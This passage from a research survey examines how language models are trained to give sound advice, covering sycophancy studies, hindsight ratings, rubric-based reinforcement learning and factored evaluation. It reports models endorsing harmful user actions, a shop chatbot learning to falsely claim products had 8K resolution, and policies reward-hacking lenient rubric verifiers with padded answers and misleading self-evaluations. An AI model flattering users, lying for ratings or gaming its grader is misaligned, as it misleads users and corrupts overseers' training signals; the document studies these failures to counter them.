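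Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the invented surgery example, a penalty of 1.79 on the welcome but unsound answer would keep it at half of all answers. They derive this remedy mathematically but do not test it. The remedy also requires someone to judge which beliefs are false. That is possible for "laser surgery never causes dry eyes", but "I think the operation would be worth it for me" may be true of one person and false of another.

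### Personal and medical advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, March 2026), the largest study of sycophancy in personal advice, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. The Decoder describes someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply on Reddit was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

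Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict and put things right. According to the study's October 2025 preprint, it also made them trust the model more. This is a problem for training on ratings, because people placed more trust in the model that gave them worse advice. The 11 models predate the preprint, so the 49% may not hold for current models.

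Medical sycophancy depends heavily on the question. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which covers 500 medical questions, the odds of a sycophantic answer varied about 67-fold between questions but only 3.2-fold between models. In longer conversations, the odds were 2.62 times as high for users who said they were physicians as for laypeople. Deferring to a doctor is often sensible, but it makes the doctor's mistakes more likely to go uncorrected. The overall rate of sycophantic answers to questions about symptoms and diagnosis was 5.5%, and it was somewhat lower with grounding, which usually means giving the model reference material. These questions have textbook answers that can contradict the user, so the low rate is only weak reassurance about questions that don't, such as whether to have an operation.

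Giving a trained model information about the user can make it more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invited undue agreement. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, whereas a long stretch of unrelated analytical text slightly lowered it. This is a problem when someone asks whether to have a medical procedure, because good advice has to take account of their circumstances and preferences.

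### Expert raters

Developers could replace lay raters with eye surgeons, who know the complication rates and would notice an invented statistic. Suppose surgeons choose the sounder answer 85% of the time when all else is equal. Soundness would then add 1.73 to an answer's reward in the invented example, instead of 0.08. If length, tone and agreement swayed surgeons as much as laypeople, they would still choose the sound but unwelcome answer only 47% of the time. Surgeons are probably harder to sway, so 47% is probably too low, but developers should still measure raters' biases as well as their knowledge.

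Skilled raters also disagree with one another, and they can make the same mistakes. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, different raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.49 with the results of the full set of tests. The raters mostly tried a few simple inputs, so they tended to miss the same errors. A reward model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would miss those errors too. The raters were students with ten minutes per program, and doctors given more time to rate medical answers might do better. Developers can also have physicians write grading criteria in advance, or show raters a model's criticism of each answer.

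Using expert raters doesn't ensure that answers reflect the asker's values. Two surgeons could agree on every risk of an operation to correct eyesight and still prefer different answers because one of them hates wearing glasses. Fitting a single reward to both surgeons' votes produces a compromise between their preferences, which may not match the patient's.

### Rating the advice afterwards

Experts who rate advice still have to predict how it will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reliance on prediction is the main weakness of ordinary ratings, because an answer can earn a high rating by making the rater too optimistic. It proposes collecting ratings after raters have seen the consequences.

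In a test of this, 200 people used a simulated online shop. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot which products met it. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the item. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the rest used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

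| Chatbot's training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Benefit to the customer | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The benefit was −1 if the product failed the requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The cheapest suitable product therefore scored 1. The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one helped its customers and the other left them, on average, worse off than if they had bought nothing.

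Delayed ratings would be harder to use for surgery than they were in the shop experiment. Buyers found out within minutes, and with certainty, whether their television had 8K resolution. A surgical patient might wait years to learn the outcome, and their rating would still reflect luck as well as the quality of the advice. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating, and neither would someone who kept their glasses instead of having eye surgery.

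Liang and colleagues avoid waiting for the real outcome by simulating it during training, a method they call *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. The chatbot advises a simulated customer, who decides what to buy. A larger language model, acting as a *world model*, then generates what happens next, and a simulated rater compares two such interactions after seeing their results. The main experiments used no human ratings in training. With immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't, and customers' satisfaction rose while the benefit to them fell. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and benefit both rose, and the chatbot also became more truthful on standard tests unrelated to shopping.

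The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot describes the product. If the chatbot falsely promises that a television has 8K resolution, the simulated television still lacks it, so the chatbot gains nothing from the promise. In the shop, a table listed every product's true features. A simulator for eye surgery would need the complication rates for this kind of patient and a way to predict how much they would mind dry eyes or miss their glasses. Even if the world model made mistakes, the outcome still wouldn't depend on the chatbot's description, but the mistakes would affect what the chatbot learned. For example, if the simulator underestimated complications, training would reward recommending surgery to people who would be better off keeping their glasses.

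A simulator could show the rater the same person's life both with surgery and with glasses, which waiting for the real outcome cannot do. The comparison would be only as good as the medical knowledge and the information about the patient that went into it.

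## Training against expert checklists graded by a model

In *rubric-based reinforcement learning*, an expert writes a list of what a good answer should contain, called a rubric. A model scores each answer against the rubric, and the policy is trained on those scores. An eye surgeon can therefore write the rubric once instead of reading every answer the policy writes during training, of which there may be a million. A criterion such as "mentions dry eyes" concerns only what the answer contains, so a pleasant tone is less likely to raise the reward than when someone is asked which answer they prefer.

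### From a checklist to a reward

Training usually still relies on GRPO, and only the source of the reward changes.

1. For each training question, an expert or a language model writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight.
2. A model called a *verifier* reads each of the policy's answers and decides, criterion by criterion, whether the answer meets it.
3. Software adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight.

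The reward is therefore

*R* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Some criteria describe faults, such as inventing a statistic, and an answer earns their weight by avoiding the fault. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that the right-or-wrong reward used for mathematics is this same formula with a single criterion. Developers can also mix the two. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that used automatic checks for questions with known answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and did better than with either alone.

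Here is an invented rubric for the surgery question, with two answers graded against it.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for contraindications (reasons not to operate on this person, such as a thin cornea) | 3 | No | Yes |
| States the risk of complications | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Covers the cost | 1 | Yes | No |
| Describes the recovery | 1 | Yes | No |
| Mentions alternatives | 1 | Yes | No |
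| Explains the follow-up care | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **0.6** |

Answer A gets the higher reward, although it could send someone with unsuitable eyes for an operation. The rubric's author gave contraindications three times the weight of cost, but the four light criteria are worth 4 points together, more than the 3 points answer A loses for contraindications.

### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations, which cover seven themes, including emergencies. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. An answer gains points for the criteria it meets and loses points for its faults, and its score is its net points divided by the points available. A subset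 of 1,000 difficult conversations, HealthBench Hard, makes it easier to tell strong models apart.

The leading models doubled their average score within a year, but the same survey describes a drop of about a third in worst-case performance. The models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. A successor, HealthBench Professional (2026), tests models on real chats with clinicians. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that frontier evaluations have begun to penalise longer answers on HealthBench. A long answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so without a penalty a model can raise its score by writing more.

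A HealthBench score also depends heavily on which model grades the answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and used two judge models to grade it before and after training. Qwen3-4B's score out of 100 rose from 26.6 to 32.1 when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 38.1 to 55.8 when graded by a model from the same family as the verifier used in training. Published scores are therefore comparable only if the same judge produced them, and a judge related to the training verifier may make training look much more successful than it was.

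### What rubric training gains

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, ran one of the first tests of rubrics as a training reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. A stronger model had turned a reference answer to each question into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. For comparison, they trained other copies on ratings from a judge that saw no rubric and scored each answer from 1 to 10.

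Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric method improved on this baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench after medical training. After science training, the relative improvement was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. In this method, the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives the answer a single rating. The weighted sum did somewhat worse, and one fixed list of general criteria for every question did worse still.

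Another experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What the judge had when rating answers in training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
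| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |

Giving the judge a reference answer without any rubric produced about two-thirds of the total improvement. Adding rubrics gained about four more points, and rubrics that a model wrote from a good reference answer were as useful as the physicians' own. Experts could therefore save work by writing one answer per question instead of a full list of weighted criteria.

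GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, was the judge both during training and in the main tests. Some of the HealthBench gain may therefore come from the trained model learning what GPT-4o mini accepts. The multiple-choice gain is less vulnerable to this problem because those questions have known answers, but it is much smaller.

### Vague questions give vague rubrics

A reference answer to "Should I have laser eye surgery?" would have to be written for a particular person. Without details about that person, very many answers could be good, and a rubric's writer tends to fall back on criteria such as "gives an accurate and balanced account of the risks". *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls such a criterion *presupposing*, because the verifier must already know what an accurate account would be. A *constitutive* criterion includes the knowledge needed to apply it, as in "says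 that a thin cornea can rule out the operation". Verifiers' average agreement with a reference judge was 0.72 on constitutive criteria and 0.61 on presupposing ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 59 of the 5,386 criteria were presupposing, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

One remedy is to narrow the question, but a careless rewrite can make things worse. In one example, someone asked how much testosterone is safe in men. A model rewrote this to ask for the upper limit in a named 2018 guideline, and the rubric then required an exact figure from that guideline. All four of the policy's sampled answers failed all six criteria. GRPO learns only from differences between the answers' scores, so this question provided no training signal.

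Zhang and colleagues instead took important points from strong models' answers and built a realistic case around one or two of them. They turned the testosterone question into one about a doctor reviewing a powerlifter's unusually high test result. Ten of its 13 criteria now distinguished between the policy's answers. Training on rewritten questions raised the policy's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, from 71.0 to 76.5, while rubric training on the original questions lowered it to 68.6. The policy also improved on legal tasks it had not trained on, including by 10.7 points on giving advice, but these gains come from single training runs.

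A suitable rewrite of the surgery question might describe a patient with a thin cornea and ask what the surgeon should rule out first. An expert could write an exact rubric for that, and practising on it might teach a policy to look for contraindications. But the rewrite leaves out whether the person should have the operation, so the policy gets no reward for weighing a daily nuisance against a small risk to someone's sight. That weighing is a large part of what made the original question open-ended.

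### What verifiers wrongly accept

A verifier can misapply even an exact criterion. Zhang and colleagues had people check 100 verdicts from each of five models, and the models agreed with the human labels 75–86% of the time. The people could see the models' verdicts, which may have inflated the agreement. The models made different kinds of mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly accepted 25 answers and wrongly rejected none, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected 13.

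Wrong acceptances are especially dangerous in training, because the policy tries many ways of writing an answer and those that a verifier wrongly accepts become more common. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. The Scale AI team, which included several of the people behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. For each set, they trained one copy with a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, and another with a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B.

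Three leading models from different companies formed a reference panel that took no part in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel models marked as unmet. If the newly credited criteria are worth 10 points and all three models reject criteria worth 4 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%.

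| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak verifier, the panel judged nearly two-thirds of the policy's apparent new progress to be false. This rate excludes criteria the policy already met, so it is not the share of all credits that were false. In medicine, the rate rose similarly for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, by about 25 percentage points, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest model.

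The verifiers made three main kinds of error, in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, for example by mentioning the risk of dry eyes when the criterion also required infection. They gave credit for things the answer only implied, such as why a thin cornea matters. And they accepted related statements in place of the required ones, such as a remark about tired eyes instead of dry eyes. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

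On HealthBench, which a different model graded, the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier finished at 31.6. The weak verifier's own scores kept rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have had no reason to stop training.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that doesn't require a second judge. The policy writes some answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software then compares the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns to cover the right points without seeing the rubric, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

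In the same experiment, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric. Without the rubric, the copy trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38. The untrained model could therefore already write much of what the rubrics required, and it mostly lacked information about which points to include.

### When a better rubric score means a worse answer

A verifier can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a poor answer if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's medical answers from before and after training with the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when its members judged the answers without a rubric.

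| Quality, rated without a rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria against errors or unwanted material carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list ten facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the weighting and the problem as a correlation, since they did not test whether training on a rebalanced rubric would fix it.

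The 78.4% also depends on the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training produced. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. Each configuration had only one training run, and every judge was a model.

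### Adding up the criteria or grouping them

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, looked for the cause of this reversal in the weighted sum. It gave medical answers two scores. *Coverage* is the usual HealthBench score, based on each conversation's own rubric. *Appropriateness* is based on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used. These criteria test whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example by telling them clearly that they need emergency care.

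Ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a typical failure, the trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

Even before training, the reward favored naming checklist items without discussing them. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it. Paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by about one point, so the effects of the deletion and the needless test were no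 larger than noise.

The proposed remedy is to group related criteria and give an answer a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the surgery rubric, the two heavy criteria could form one group worth 6 points and the four light ones another worth 4. Answer A misses the contraindications, so it loses all 6 points for the heavy group and scores 0.4. Answer B still scores 0.6, so it now ranks above Answer A.

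Grouping also changes how much each improvement adds to the reward. Suppose the policy states the complication risk 90% of the time and covers each light topic half the time, independently of the others. Under the weighted sum, checking for contraindications 10 percentage points more often adds 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to the average reward, and the same improvement on cost adds 0.01. With groups, the first improvement adds 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.054. The second adds only 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.005, because covering cost raises the reward only when the answer also covers the other three light topics. The first improvement now adds almost 11 times as much as the second, up from three times as much under the weighted sum.

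The researchers' full method, ProRubric, uses a model to sort each checklist into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description. It also adds a *failure clause* to each group, which names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. The following table compares ProRubric with other changes. Each result is an average over three training runs.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
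|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria counting three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights barely helped. Grouping the same criteria recovered almost a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of the loss. But a single overall rating worked as well as ProRubric, so strict grouping isn't the only way to avoid the problem. Gunjal and colleagues had also got their best results with an overall rating.

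After training with ProRubric, the model's answers were still far less appropriate than before training. ProRubric adds the groups' points together, so longer answers can still score higher, and the trained model's answers remained about three times as long as the untrained model's. Very large groups also give GRPO fewer differences in reward to learn from. The surgery rubric can produce 11 different rewards when scored as a weighted sum, four when split into two groups, and two when treated as a single group. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, all the answers to a question received the same reward for about two-thirds of the questions.

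Imitation without reinforcement learning did better on these medical tests. The researchers trained another copy of the model to reproduce existing answers, each the highest-scoring of six on its rubric. It reached 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric on coverage. It did worse on subjects the rubrics didn't cover, losing 5.7 points on a medical exam. The result still suggests that using a rubric to choose good examples can be safer than using it as a reward for hundreds of training steps.

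The size of the fall in appropriateness is much less certain than its direction. The loss was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, but only 8.2 with the judge related to the training verifier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians' verdicts was 0.62 on a standard measure, close to the average physician's 0.65, though it was lower on complex cases. The trained models were also small, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and each answered a single message without being able to ask questions. Nobody has shown that the fall would be as large in a frontier model or that clinicians reading the answers would see it.

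The effect of training also varied by subject. On a separate set of general criteria for appropriateness, ordinary rubric training lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, two model judges without rubrics disagreed almost completely about the same pairs of answers. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of the pairs it decided, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently rated the more complete answers as worth their length. Judges could disagree in the same way about an assessment of an AI system's risks, since a long list of possible harms may look thorough to one and padded to another.

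### Repairing the rubric

The most direct fix is to look for bad answers that score well and add criteria against them. A person or another model can find such answers by deliberately trying to earn a high reward with a poor one. For the surgery rubric, they might find an answer that lists every risk on the last page, and the rubric's writer could then require the main reason against surgery to come first. Mahmoud and colleagues describe earlier work in which a policy learned to add long evaluations of its own answer that misled the verifier, and the researchers wrote criteria against this. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite methods that update rubrics during training by comparing pairs of answers, because a policy may find ways to score well that nobody anticipated.

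*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested one such addition, a criterion requiring every answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the asker. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, and coverage did not fall. Some improvement was to be expected, because the criterion covers nearly the same thing as the appropriateness test. The criterion was also hard to apply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of cases in which the training verifier had failed the untrained model's answers on this criterion, and rated 52% of those verdicts unjustified.

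*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes 30–50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, without rewriting any, and calculates the reward from the rest. The grader uses the same remaining criteria for every answer to a question, so comparing the answers remains fair. If half the surgery rubric drops out, answer A might be graded on contraindications, cost and recovery, and score 2/5, or 0.4. At another step, it might be graded on complications, cost and follow-up, and score 1. A trick that satisfies a single criterion therefore no longer raises the reward every time.

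Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken this method. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, so that all three disappear half the time. This improved results further.

They trained models with GPT-4o mini as the verifier and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers every 20 steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on HealthBench Hard and from 50.4 to 57.4 on ResearchQA, a test of research questions. But this only slowed the decline in scores. On ResearchQA, the model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when trained on all the criteria. On HealthBench Hard, training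 on all the criteria and stopping at the peak would have given 31.2, higher than the 30.1 average from dropping criteria. But finding that peak requires a better judge than GPT-4o mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much.

Dropout also cannot add a criterion that the author forgot. Averaged over many steps, it favours the same answers as the full rubric, so it mainly helps against tricks that depend on a few criteria.

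### Whether a cheap verifier is enough

Plesner and colleagues conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough for training. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing their 235-billion-parameter verifier with a 32-billion-parameter one left the trained policy's quality essentially unchanged. These findings seem to conflict with the verifier exploitation that Mahmoud and colleagues measured.

A small calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose an answer truly meets a share *p* of its criteria, all with equal weight. The verifier wrongly accepts a fraction *a* of the criteria that the answer fails, and wrongly rejects a fraction *b* of those that it meets. The average reward is then

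(1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, an answer that meets half its criteria gets 0.55 on average and one that meets 60% gets 0.62, so the better answer still scores higher. As long as the grader's mistakes are equally likely for every answer, they add noise and slow training but don't change what it rewards.

Suppose instead that the verifier is more lenient towards answers with many bullet points, so that adding them raises *a* to 0.5. The answer that meets half its criteria then gets 0.70, though its content is no better. The policy gains 0.15 from adding bullet points but only 0.07 from meeting another tenth of the criteria. The verifiers' tendency to credit related or implied material is closer to this case, because a policy can learn to write more of that material.

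The length of training matters too. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak verifier had produced almost nine-tenths of the strong verifier's HealthBench gain by step 200. Someone who stopped there could reasonably have judged the weak verifier good enough, because the gap opened only afterwards. The wording of the criteria probably also helps explain Zhang and colleagues' result. Their rubrics contained the facts needed to apply them, which left the verifier less to judge.

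Stopping early would not have prevented the loss of appropriateness. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its medical training with frequent checks, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. A better verifier would not correct the weighted sum either. On the surgery rubric, even a perfect verifier would give 0.7 to the answer that overlooks the contraindications and 0.6 to the one that checks for them.

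## Splitting a question into parts that a non-expert can check

Whoever writes a rubric has to know which criteria matter. A patient who has never heard of contraindications cannot write a criterion about them or tell whether someone else's rubric has left it out. Factored evaluation also asks the experts which factors matter, and the patient checks their answers by asking easier questions. It is based on *factored cognition*, which Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes as dividing the thinking behind a hard question into small pieces that people can supervise without knowing the big picture.

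### From a clinical trial to a decision

Ought works through the surgery question in levels. At each level, two experts (or two samples from a policy) give rival answers, and the asker has to choose between them.

1. *Which factors does the most recent clinical trial mention?* The asker reads the trial and picks the list that matches it.
2. *Which factors should I consider?* One expert says appearance and effectiveness, and another says fraud and mutations. The asker may not know which list is better, but can compare both with the factors in the trial and in the ten Reddit posts.
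3. *How do surgery and glasses compare on those factors?* The asker can take one factor at a time and, within each factor, one study at a time.
4. *Given those comparisons, what should I do?* The asker now chooses between "yes" and "no".

The chosen answer earns the reward at every level. Rewards for the first kind of question teach the policy to read trials reliably, so the asker can use its readings to judge lists of factors. Rewards for good lists teach it to list factors reliably, so the asker can use its lists to judge comparisons, and so on up to the decision. Someone who can check only what a trial report contains could then reward the policy for its advice on the decision.

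This reasoning resembles a proof by induction and rests on two assumptions. The first is that judges choose correctly on questions that are not split further, which is plausible when the task is reading a trial report. The second is that a judge who has correct answers to the subquestions combines them correctly. This is a much stronger assumption, because a person could have an accurate list of risks and costs and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

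### Iterated amplification

Ought describes factored evaluation as effectively the same as an earlier proposal, *iterated amplification*, combined with reinforcement learning. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out iterated amplification, which works in rounds and is meant for tasks that no single person can perform or judge, such as designing a city's transit system.

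1. A person receives a question and writes a few subquestions. Copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers into one.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part of the work, so that it can produce many more examples.
3. The main model learns to give the combined answer directly, without asking subquestions.
4. The improved model answers the subquestions in the next round, so the person can now tackle slightly harder questions.

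At first the model answers at random, so it gives the person no useful help. It learns to copy the simple answers the person can give alone, then the answers that take one level of subquestions, then two. Each round adds only one level to what the model can already do, so nobody has to write out the whole tree of subquestions.

Christiano and colleagues tested this method on five artificial tasks. In one of them, the model sees a fixed rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find its position after 20 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 10, and then where an item starting there ends up after 10 more. A short program chose the subquestions in place of a person. The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000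 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

The result shows that a model can learn from its own answers to subquestions without its errors growing out of control. It gives no evidence that people can split real questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, because the program already contained a perfect way to split each question it was given. They argue that real splits needn't be efficient, because if ten copies of the model working together do even 10% better than one copy, the group's answers are still worth learning from.

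### Judges who could read 650 characters

Ought wanted to learn whether people could do what the program had done. It first asked participants to split a task and complete the pieces, and in March 2019 it switched to having them split up the work of judging finished answers. Ought explained that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and that a judgement between two answers can serve directly as a reward. It added that judging answers lets people use existing experts, without having to reproduce their skill through small subtasks.

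In a typical experiment, a judge had to decide what the writer of an album review thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One answered honestly, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review or lie about where a quotation came from. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing an answer. Each question went to a new judge, who saw two rival answers to it and could also ask further questions.

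Another example concerned Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice. The judge had never heard of it and had to decide whether it could have worked. One approach was to ask for the best argument for the first answer, and then ask a judge who knew nothing else about the case how strong that argument was.

By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. It had expected good strategies to emerge as participants played to win, but many of their strategies worked only for the game's rules and the album reviews. Even skilled participants made careless mistakes, so Ought planned to give each piece of work to several people and have them vote. The trees also grew very large. One ran for more than two months, with 22 people working on 195 assignments and 42 subquestions, and never produced an answer to the original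 question. Ought then let the two experts agree to explore a single branch and concede the rest, which allowed trees to finish but left most of each argument unexamined.

Language models could not yet replace people at splitting questions. Ought trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, to split estimation questions such as how many cells there are in a tiny frog. The natural split there is to ask for the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then divide the first by the second. The model's splits matched the human ones 15% of the time.

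### Film reviews, one step at a time

In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which reported a more controlled experiment with ready-made arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they could call true or false with at least 90% confidence. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Ought called the result a claim tree. A depth-0 tree is the claim alone, a depth-1 tree supports it directly with quotations, and a depth-2 tree has a layer of subclaims in between.

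Each judge saw a single step of a tree. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true, assuming all the subclaims were. Ought collected 2,722 judgements and analysed the 49 trees that had at least four judgements for every step. Without any evidence, participants did no better than chance, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims.

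Ought turned the estimates into a verdict using a *weakest-link rule*, which accepts a claim only if every step in its tree passes. This makes sense because one broken step is enough to ruin an argument. For example, proving that an operation is cheap, quick and popular doesn't make up for a failed step from those facts to "it is safe for you".

To decide whether a step passed, Ought compared a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates with a threshold. The following table gives depth-2 results for four settings. *Precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, and *recall* is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted.

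| Estimate used for each step | Minimum to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, and the first row has high precision, but on a very small sample. With seven or eight judgements per step, the 1st percentile is almost the lowest estimate anyone gave, so one very doubtful judge at one step could cause a whole tree to be rejected. The procedure accepted only 11 claims, 10 of them true. Even if Ought had fixed the setting in advance, that result would be compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. Ought instead chose the setting after seeing the data, as the one with the highest recall among those with precision above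 0.80. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, not far below the last two rows.

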